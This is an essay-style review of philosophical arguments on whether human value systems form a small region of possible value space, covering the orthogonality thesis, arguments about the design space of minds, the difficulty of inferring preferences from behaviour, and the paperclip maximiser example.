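# Whether human value systems form a small region within the space of possible value systems

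## The claim and where it comes from

The claim that human value systems form a small region within the space of possible value systems is a thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Its defenders hold that the things people care about, however varied they seem to us, are similar compared with everything a mind could care about. Writers on AI safety rely on the thesis because, if it is true, a machine's capability alone is no reason to assume that it will share human values.

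A value system is everything that determines what an agent prefers for its own sake. It can take any form, such as written rules, feelings, or connection strengths in a neural network. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A father who works overtime to pay for his daughter's schooling wants the wages as a means, while her happiness may well be a final goal. A value space is a set of possible value systems together with a stated way of describing each one, much as a paint catalogue pairs every colour with three numbers. Without that description, we couldn't say which value systems are near each other. The human region is the part of a value space that the value systems of actual humans occupy.

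### Bostrom's cluster and the orthogonality thesis

A well-known statement of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds, and places human minds in "a small and fairly tight cluster" within it. His examples are the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. He argues that their personalities seem vastly different because people judge difference by comparison with other people, but that the two are very similar relative to all logically possible minds.

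He supports this by pointing out that the two are nearly identical "in terms of neural architecture, at least." Someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose, and a microscope would show the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters in both. He concedes in a footnote that differences that look small to the eye can be functionally profound.

Bostrom then turns to motives and argues from evolutionary history. If intelligent aliens exist and evolved, it would not be very surprising if they cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or offspring, and members of a social species might also show loyalty to their group or resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things at all. Its only final goal could conceivably be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom adds that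 such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

The argument from evolution does not depend on the argument from anatomy, and is even in slight tension with it. Bostrom's alien might have a nervous system quite unlike a human one, but on his account it would still share many human motives because natural selection shaped it too.

Bostrom then introduces what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along a perpendicular axis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which he thinks an agent can apply to any goal. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues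 that the thesis doesn't depend on it, since an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. The thesis also doesn't require such an agent to be reasonable. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday. Bostrom is content for philosophers to call this man irrational, so long as they grant that he could still be superb at planning.

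The thesis comes with caveats. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent's motivations may have to be integrated with its decision-making to count as its own, which also takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints weak in 2012. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), an online critique, notes that his later text drops the word "weak", and objects that large ranges of goals are still incompatible with large ranges of intelligence. Another important caveat, given in a footnote, is that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

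### Yudkowsky's dot

The picture is older than Bostrom's paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was already writing about "minds-in-general" in a book chapter on machine intelligence, Yudkowsky (2002). *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a blog post, Yudkowsky (2008), maps the possible minds as a great sphere, with humanity as a tiny dot. The dot sits inside an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be far cleverer than people but would still be people in a recognisable sense. A wider region around the ellipse holds whatever such minds might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds every other possible mind. Yudkowsky compares a word for "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, and concludes that the question of what AIs will do has no single answer.

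Why should all of humanity fit in a dot? His reason is that humans reproduce sexually, and he had set out the argument a day earlier. As Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, explains it, a complex adaptation is a piece of biological machinery that needs many genes working together. Suppose that gene B is useful only to animals that also carry gene A. Selection will barely favour B until A has become common, so such machinery accumulates one gene at a time, each new part resting on parts that nearly everyone already has. Now suppose instead that an adaptation needs six genes and that each of them, independently, occurs in one tenth of the population. The chance that an individual has all six is

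\[
0.1^6 = 0.000001,
\]

or one in a million. Working copies would almost never appear, and parents who had one would pass on a scrambled set. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species must be universal. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He allows a single exception, for differences between the sexes, and says that humans must otherwise be very nearly clones.

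Tooby and Cosmides had already used this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) to reconcile a universal human psychology with the great genetic variety biologists had found within species. In their view, the genetic differences between people mostly produce differences of degree in the components of shared mechanisms, and most of these differences are by-products of evolution or noise.

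Readers of Yudkowsky's post found exceptions. One pointed out that gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population carries gene A, provided that B does not harm the rest. The selection pressure is then five times weaker, but it may still be enough. Others raised frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant is an advantage while it is rare and a handicap once it is common, so it persists without taking over. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) relays an argument from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending that minor adaptations can spread quickly through a population and have powerful effects. These replies do not refute the core of the argument, since no one in the exchange identified a human group with a complex mental organ that other humans lack. But they cast doubt on the assumption that small differences in machinery have small effects, and Bostrom's footnote also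 leaves open the possibility that the effects are large.

Yudkowsky also considers only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A statement that all such minds have some property, he writes, has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a statement that at least one has it has the same number of chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, gives the same reasoning with a billion yes-or-no design choices. These figures count designs, and a great many designs could share one goal, so the figures do not by themselves show how large the human region is. *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* nonetheless presents it as fact that human minds are a tiny subset of possible minds, citing Yudkowsky.

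### From brains to goals

Bostrom moves from the layers of the cortex to the motives of machines in about a page. Yudkowsky's post moves from shared brain architecture to warnings about predicting what a mind will do. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that humans occupy a tiny volume of mind space because they all have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, and that somewhere in the rest of that space are minds with almost any kind of goal. Since neurons and genes are not values, the inference needs the further premise that minds built alike will also have similar final goals, and none of these texts argues for that premise at length.

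Phil Goetz attacked something close to this premise in the comments on the 2008 post. Yudkowsky had opened the post with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and then said that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large, but he called the argument from ATP synthase invalid because the molecule is a building block, and life builds very different things from the same blocks. He parodied the argument by reasoning that, because the word "the" is identical in English poems, novels and legal documents, a play and a novel from two different countries might have less in common than *Hamlet* has with the menu of an English restaurant.

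A defender replied that Goetz had missed the point, arguing that evolution locks working parts in place because other parts come to depend on them. AI designers face no such restriction, the defender said, so AI designs need not form a natural class as living things do. This reasonably explains why machines might lack the parts that organisms share, but it doesn't answer Goetz's objection that shared parts don't make wholes similar. That objection also applies, with little change, to Bostrom's point about brains. Types of neuron and neurotransmitters are building blocks, while a value system seems more like a whole built from them, as a document is built from words like "the".

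Another reader asked where cats would go on the map, since they also have an amygdala, a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. If brain parts determined the placement, cats would be close to humans, but nobody expects a cat to care about justice or its reputation after death.

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, the evolved mechanisms that all humans share, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. They claim uniformity only for the innate part and expect the manifest part to vary between individuals and cultures. A value system includes everything an agent has come to prefer for its own sake, including learned preferences, so much of it is manifest. A taste for sweetness may be innate, but a monk's devotion to his order depends on the circumstances of his life. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this limit. When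 a reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* asked whether ideas obey the same rule as genes, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky replied that they do not, since people can change many parts of an idea or an artefact at once. The genetic argument therefore does not cover values transmitted by culture.

The orthogonality thesis also casts doubt on the premise. Arbital points to mathematical specifications of idealised agents in which the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, can be chosen freely. Two such agents could match in every other detail and want opposite things, which would put them close together in a space of designs but far apart in most spaces of values. Conversely, a reply to *A rejection of the orthogonality thesis* observes that many different cognitive mechanisms may serve the same goal, so a wide variety of minds need not have a wide variety of goals.

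The step still has some support. The genetic argument implies that some motivational machinery is universal, including emotions, which are closer to values than neuron types are. Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in all known societies, which includes humour, storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people everywhere seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions. This is some evidence that human value systems have a common core. How much that core includes is an empirical question, and the evidence covers only humans, so claims about how far human value systems are from other possible ones need separate support.

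The better support probably comes from looking at the process that gives a mind its motives, as Bostrom did with his aliens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy does this in *The space of minds*, a post from November 2025 that describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of intelligences. Natural selection gave animals fear, drives for status and reproduction, and many adaptations for dealing with one another. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their dispositions from imitating human text, from training that rewards success at set tasks, and from tests of what users like. Karpathy thinks this difference in pressures matters more than the difference between neurons and chips. He also admits that the contrast is less clear because the models learn from human writing. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, has objected more broadly that the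 learning processes able to produce powerful minds may confine them to a much smaller part of the space.

### Four claims under one picture

Anton Geraschenko put his finger on a habit of this debate. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that people can read the orthogonality thesis as true but useless when they defend it, and as useful but implausible when they want it to do some work, without noticing the switch. The image of a dot in a sphere invites the same slide, because it can stand for any of four claims:

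- Possibility: some possible value systems are not human ones.
- Dimension: possible value systems vary along more independent directions than human value systems do.
- Size: the human region is small under some measure, that is, under some rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to the parts of a value space.
- Prediction: the AI systems that people actually build will have value systems outside the human region.

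The claim that value systems very unlike human ones are possible is well supported. Tooby and Cosmides remark that an information-processing mechanism could, in principle, link any imaginable input to any imaginable behaviour. For example, the smell of excrement repels people but attracts dung flies. Arbital has a thought experiment about intelligent agents, in which aliens offer humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat, do science and plan ahead. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same factual questions and reach the same answers. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, so that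 pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

The vastness of mind space adds very little support to this case, as Arbital acknowledges. An argument from the number of possible minds would work equally well for any property, including believing that 2 + 2 = 5. According to the entry, it supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis for someone who does not already accept the thesis. The paperclip argument adds more support, without referring to how much of mind space humans occupy.

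The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that at least one agent of a certain kind could exist, and Arbital words it that way. The dimension claim does not follow from it, because a mind that cared about tidiness a thousand times more than any person ever has would lie outside the human region, but along a direction in which people already differ. The size claim does not follow either, because the human region could still fill most of the space even if one mind lies outside it. Bostrom's "tight cluster" and Yudkowsky's dot are both claims about size, but neither author defines a value space or a measure, so it is hard to say what observation or proof would count against them.

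The prediction claim has practical consequences, but it is the claim the picture does least to establish. Engineers might hit even a very small human region if they aimed at it competently, and they might miss a very large one if they aimed elsewhere. Bostrom's paper allows for this. He lists ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want, and one is to ask what goal its designers meant to give it, if they were competent enough to succeed. Another is inheritance, since a digital copy of a human brain might keep the motives of the person copied, although he warns that the copying could corrupt them. Arbital also says that the orthogonality thesis leaves open what researchers will want to build. It concludes from the thesis that people can build a nice AI, but that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

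Some published defences of the orthogonality thesis target a position that few critics need to hold. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Stuart Armstrong, another defender of the thesis, argues only against the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Refuting that view shows that artificial agents' goals could vary, but it doesn't show whether most of those goals would resemble human ones.

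A narrow range of achievable goals could still be bad for humans. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that perhaps only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that goals friendly to humans might not be among them. He did not think this was the most likely outcome, but he gave it a significant probability. If he is right that this is possible, the orthogonality thesis could be false and the prediction claim could still be true.

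## What counts as a value system

Each of those four claims compares one set of value systems with another, so it depends on what counts as a value system. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists give different answers, which conflict even in ordinary cases, such as a child who points at the wrong tray of sweets. Some goals that can be written down may also not be goals that any possible agent could have. If there are many such goals, the space is smaller than it looks, and the human region may fill more of it.

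### Candidates for a point in value space

Economists usually represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. A utility function ranks all possible outcomes, including ones the agent will never face, and it can describe the preferences of a person, a company or a machine.

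A utility function describes human values poorly. People violate the consistency conditions, for example by reversing a choice when the same options are described in different words, so strictly speaking they have no consistent utility function. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, considers what the function leaves out a much more serious problem. In a test called Less Is More, children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. A utility function inferred from their pointing would rank two treats above five, which is surely not what they want. A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it, and a single ranking of options cannot represent that conflict. The ranking also doesn't show whether someone enjoys a thing or merely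 craves it, although the brain handles liking and wanting by distinct processes.

Sotala also objects that a bare ranking gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited control could not have worked out that they would lose little by the change, because that depends on why they wanted control.

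Some of these objections apply only to a utility function inferred from choices. The child's true function could rank five treats above two, and the pointing would then be a mistake. But we can give that reply only if we have another way to find out what the child wants.

Another approach treats the pattern of choices itself as the value system, without assuming hidden wants behind it. Economists call this revealed preference. Similarly, Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. This approach can describe any human, even one whose choices are inconsistent, but it can't count any choice as a mistake. The three-year-olds simply prefer two treats, and a smoker who tries to quit and fails has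 the same values as one who never wanted to quit, if they smoke on the same occasions.

Sotala instead defines values by what happens in a person's mind, borrowing from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. A reward is an immediate signal, while the value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. For example, a hungry person who can cook should value a full fridge highly, even though the reward comes only when they eat. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain may store at least part of this valuation as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept. Affect behaves in some ways like a learned valuation, spreading from a situation to whatever leads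 to it, much as a learning program passes the value of one state to the states before it. Someone who fears snakes, for instance, may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one.

This definition also separates final goals from means. A concept is an intrinsic value if the person would go on valuing it after the original reward stopped, and an instrumental one if its appeal would fade. The definition fits humans better than a utility function does, because one person can have warm feelings about two things that conflict. Sotala admits that the framework is too vague so far to make new predictions, does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian moral judgements.

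Sotala's definition also rules out comparing human values with the goals of minds that have no feelings. For example, a program that calculates digits of pi because its designers wrote that goal into its code has no affect and has never received a reward. Under this definition it has no values, so it would lie neither inside nor outside the human region.

*Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, a blog post, goes to the other extreme and defines a value system as all of an entity's stated and revealed preferences, its decision rules, its utility function, and whatever else it uses to make decisions. The definition covers humans, aliens and machines, and it doesn't require consistency. It also includes an agent's opinions about other value systems. In one of the post's examples, Leela and Morty both eat meat and would both rather be vegan, but if they became vegan, Leela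 would be glad and Morty would regret it. They are therefore at different points in the space, even if they make the same food choices today.

The post places similar value systems close together without giving a rule for measuring similarity. Its definition of a value system also seems too broad. Two chess players who both want to win but use different rules of thumb would have different value systems, although most people would say that they differ in method. A narrower definition could include only what determines which things an agent prefers for their own sake. This would keep most of the breadth but exclude skills and factual beliefs. Applying it requires separating what an agent wants from how well it plans and what it believes.

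### Why conduct does not fix values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard that separation is. They imagine an observer who can already predict what a person will do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this conduct, written π, into two parts. One is a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into conduct and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair is compatible with the person if

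\[
p(R) = \pi .
\]

Suppose a man loses to his daughter at chess every evening. He may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or not care and move the pieces out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behavior. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behavior.

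This differs from the usual ambiguities in inferring what an agent wants. Doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. If the agent always chooses perfectly, observers can resolve other ambiguities by watching it in more environments. Here the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment, so more observation wouldn't help. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the shortfall is at least half of the worst one possible under some reward function compatible with everything observed.

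The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and find that the preference for simplicity favours absurd answers:

- The person has a reward of zero for everything, and a planner that produces π whatever the reward.
- The person has a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
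- The person has a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair lets us compute π by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than π. Each of the absurd pairs needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so each is about as short as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also takes only a few lines. The hypothesis that someone wants the exact opposite of what we think, and is systematically bad at getting it, is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

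The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since an eccentric one could give the sensible explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, arguing that it must contain much detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the effect's strength for each person and each product.

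Even if people were perfectly rational, their choices would not reveal a unique set of values. Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in utilities. For example, a woman might think the chance of rain is 1/4 and assign a utility of −12 to getting soaked and −2 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Her expected utility is −12 × 1/4 = −3 if she leaves the umbrella at home and −2 × 3/4 = −1.5 if she takes it. Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and assigns −6 to getting soaked and −3 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. His expected utilities are also −3 and −1.5, so both take umbrellas. If all his other utilities differ from hers in the same proportions (half as large when it rains, 1.5 times as large when it doesn't), no choice will ever distinguish them.

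None of this proves that people have no values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer values from behavior, an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Looking inside the brain does not remove the need for them. Sotala, for example, decides that liking matters more than wanting because of an intuition that enjoyment is closer to what we care about, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Researchers can therefore use data on behavior to locate people in value space only by relying on assumptions that people make about one another, and nobody has shown that those assumptions would also work for a very different kind of mind.

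### The case that nearly any goal is possible

The case that almost any goal could be some agent's final goal has four premises:

1. Reasoning can correct a desire only by correcting a belief about its object or about the means to it.
2. An agent with true beliefs and consistent values could therefore have almost any final goal without making a mistake in reasoning.
3. For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
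4. If people can build such agents at all, they could build them with almost any goal.

The first premise comes from David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he attacks the old view that rational creatures should regulate their actions by reason and subdue any motive that opposes it. He argues that reason discovers facts and logical relations, and that it can remove a passion only when the passion depends on a mistake. If I want a fruit because I think it tastes delicious, I stop wanting it when you convince me that it doesn't. Hume concludes that without such a mistake, no preference is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over the scratching of his finger.

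The philosopher Sharon Street defends something like the second premise in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it already values. Critics reply with characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, such as Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who aims only to maximise the suffering of others and whose values are consistent. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people, and suggests that this sounds absurd because we don't fully imagine how different he would be from any human being. If she is right, coherence alone rules out very few value systems.

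Armstrong argues for the third and fourth premises and, like Bostrom, does not need the first two, since an agent could exist even if its goal were irrational. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, partly because a mind could want to be stupid, as Bostrom had noted. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check, would also cripple any agent that had it. He sets such goals aside but keeps goals that are impossible to achieve, since an agent can still try to disprove a law of logic.

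For the remaining goals, Armstrong first appeals to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer specifies. AIXI cannot be computed, but an agent with its abilities and some goal G could try to design a smaller agent that would pursue G in our universe. If it could succeed, the smaller agent is possible. Someone who denies that such an agent is possible must also hold that a human society with a million years, ample resources and a strong motive would fail to design an efficient agent with goal G. They must further hold that the society could not pursue G effectively itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

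He then considers what agents people could build. A digital copy of a person would have that person's goals, and humans have ranged from religious saints to serial killers and self-cannibals. Designers could extend this range by putting a threatened planner and a simple threatener into one machine, since a person with a gun to their head will pursue almost any task. For goals beyond human ability, they could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and attach it to a human-level agent with goal G. The agent would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one best for G.

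Armstrong has good arguments that the variety is large, but they don't cover every goal that someone could write down. A reward signal requires a measurable goal, and he leaves aside the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Whether the threatened planner counts as an example depends on the definition of a value system. The whole machine has goal G by Armstrong's behavioural test, but the planner inside it wants only to avoid punishment, just as the person at gunpoint wants only to live. If the goals have to be the planner's own, this example adds nothing to the space. The digital copies do add to it, but they already have human goals. Armstrong says his argument is weaker against the possibility that large categories of goals are out of reach than against the view that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals.

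### Limits from making sense of an agent

Some philosophers doubt that a mind could have just any goal, because an agent's wants have to make sense alongside the rest of what it thinks and does. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. A listener who took him seriously would ask what was desirable about it. He might enjoy the mud, treat it as a symbol, or like having something to call his own. If he rejects every such answer, we can no longer make sense of the claim that he wants the mud.

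This requirement excludes only desires for which the agent could give no answer when asked what good they see in the object. Anscombe thinks that this good can take many forms, so saucers of mud remain possible objects of desire. She even finds sense in Satan's resolve, in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, to make evil his good, because he could say that it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. The requirement also concerns our concept of wanting, so an optimiser that filled the world with saucers of mud would be just as real if we declined to say that it wanted them. Bostrom allows for this when he says that the orthogonality thesis could hold for a system with no clear equivalent of beliefs and desires.

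Donald Davidson's argument could rule out far more candidate value systems. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagines an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. What the speaker says depends on what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out one without assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. In *Mental Events* (1970), he extends the principle to values, saying that we will look for a theory that makes the speaker "a lover of the good" by our own standards. In his view, a creature that no interpreter could understand in this way has no beliefs or desires.

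On a strong reading, charity would require every agent to share most of our values. This would exclude nearly everything outside the neighbourhood of the human region from value space, so the human region would be large. But interpretation seems to need only broad agreement, which shared beliefs about objects, causes and numbers may provide. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer must assume something before inferring an agent's values, but it could be enough to assume that the agent is competent, without assuming that it is nice. On this weaker reading, charity excludes agents whose beliefs and choices are incoherent, but it doesn't exclude agents for having strange goals.

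Daniel Dennett gives a similar account with more attention to machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. For people, we start by assuming desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For a chess computer, we assume a desire to win but not hunger. Dennett notes that one could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this is useless because we could already predict that it would stay put.

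The lectern example gives us a reason to reject the three absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If a person's reward function gives a point for whatever they do, we have to know what they will do before we can state the function. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real when the data can be described more briefly than by listing them. This standard excludes nearly all utility functions, at least if we count them one by one, because most assign scores with no regularity. But it allows a desire for paperclips, which summarises a vast range of actions in a few words. We can therefore infer little from the number of utility functions a limit excludes about whether the remaining ones resemble human values.

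### Limits from intelligence and reflection

Bostrom's weak constraints have similarly uneven effects. Suppose that each string of zeros and ones describes a different goal and that an agent has room for a goal of up to 1,000 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so the agent can hold fewer than one in a thousand of the goals that take up to 1,010 bits. The memory limit therefore excludes almost all goals by count, but only those with long descriptions. The goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay has a short description, while many writers think human values are very complex. If they are right, a shortage of memory would exclude human values long before it excluded the goal of counting sand.

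Requiring an agent to integrate its goals with its decision-making rules out almost no goals. The requirement excludes a robot that has the sentence "protect whales" in its memory but never uses it to choose its actions, while still allowing a robot that protects whales.

Requiring that a value system survive self-modification rules out somewhat more candidates. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, since keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. But he lists exceptions. An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others, or because others have preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also discard a part of its utility function that is too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it uses. These exceptions show that some goals are unstable in some circumstances, but they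 don't identify a large region of value systems that no stable agent could have.

Taylor thinks values and intelligence are much more closely connected. Her obliqueness thesis is that values tend to change as intelligence increases, but don't converge completely. She doesn't think an agent divides neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed. She rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that making an intelligent agent pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows.

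Several of her arguments concern coherence. Perfectly consistent preferences take too much computing power for a weak agent. A strong agent will tend towards them, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences through a series of trades that leave the agent worse off. So some values fit poorly with some levels of intelligence. But these arguments limit the form of an agent's preferences more than their content, since an agent can consistently pursue paperclips. Alone, they count more against human value systems, which are often inconsistent, than against the simple goals in Bostrom's examples.

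Another argument concerns ontology, an agent's theory of what exists. People evolved to care about things like food and social acceptance long before anyone knew modern physics. Someone who learns that the world consists of particles and fields may no longer know how to apply a value such as free will. Taylor says that nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate old values into a new ontology, and that agents who understand the world better may therefore end up with different values. She also observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to revise their values when they notice an overlooked similarity between two cases.

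Taylor's model for this kind of change is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Different versions of the algorithm may end up with different probabilities for statements that no proof can settle, but each version revises its probabilities over time so that they fit together better. Taylor suspects that values similarly depend on where an agent starts but change as it thinks.

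A defender of orthogonality could reply that only the agent's beliefs have changed and that its underlying values have not. Taylor doubts that anyone can find such a division between beliefs and values, but she doesn't prove that none exists, and she says that the arguments on both sides lack mathematical rigour. She guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, which would leave very intelligent agents with only a narrow range of goals. She admits that it is unclear what question this guess answers, and without a way to measure the angle, we can't use it to work out how much of the space is lost. Wei Dai argued in a comment on the post that alignment remains as important as ever so long as mature superintelligences could end up with different values, only some of which are ours.

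### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit's hedonist, who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, is a good test case because he shares nearly all of our concerns. Hume would find no false belief in him, and Street includes him among her eccentrics. Dennett's method also works well on him, since anyone who knows about his indifference can predict that he will book painful operations for Tuesdays. He can even answer Anscombe's question, because he chooses a Tuesday operation to avoid pain on another day, which is an ordinary thing to want. Her test applies to the wants he has, but he differs from us in lacking a concern.

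Parfit specifies that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays cares about his pain in the normal way during a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes one of her two readings of the case, in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled the operation. Street points out that the stages of his life are then effectively in conflict, because the earlier ones deliberately make sure that the Tuesday one suffers.

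Taylor's point about exploitation applies to a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose a clinic has booked him for a mildly painful procedure on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday. Just after midnight, when Tuesday is no longer in the future, he pays another £10 to change it back. He is £20 poorer and has the appointment he started with. An intelligent agent would foresee this and stop paying, either by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by signing a contract on Monday that he can't cancel. The contract would leave his indifference intact. Pressure towards coherence therefore removes the version of him that keeps paying, which is a very small part of the space of possible value systems.

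### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example of a strange agent is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Hume's and Armstrong's arguments allow such an agent. So does the weak reading of Davidson, since the AI would need accurate beliefs about steel, factories and people to make many paperclips. It would fail Anscombe's test for wanting something, because it could not say what is good about paperclips. Perhaps we shouldn't say that it wants them, then, but it would still turn wire into paperclips.

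The harder question is whether the goal would last. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a more natural category for minds of roughly human intelligence than for a mind that thinks in terms of deeper physics, which would have to decide whether a bent wire a few atoms wide counts. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* goes further and argues that any mind able to do pioneering science may have to tolerate changes in its values. According to the essay, people survive upheavals in their picture of the world because the brain holds many loosely connected perspectives and merges them. If this is the only way to survive such upheavals, a machine with a rigid paperclip goal would be too limited to become dangerous. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that we can't assume a crude goal will stay stable under open-ended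 reflection.

These arguments somewhat weaken the case for a maximiser that keeps exactly the same goal forever, but they do much less to weaken the wider claim that minds could have values very unlike ours. The conclusion of the essay on ontological crises follows only if loosely connected perspectives are the sole solution to such crises, and Bostrom's reason for agents to protect their goals counts against that conclusion. Even if the paperclip maximiser's goal did change, it might settle on some more physically natural arrangement of metal. The essay acknowledges that the maximiser could drift to an even more alien goal.

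## How the dimensions of a space of values can be counted

The dimension claim is that possible value systems vary along more independent directions than human ones do. Testing it requires counting directions. To do that, we must first decide which numbers describe a value system and when two sets of numbers describe the same one.

### Utility functions over a few outcomes

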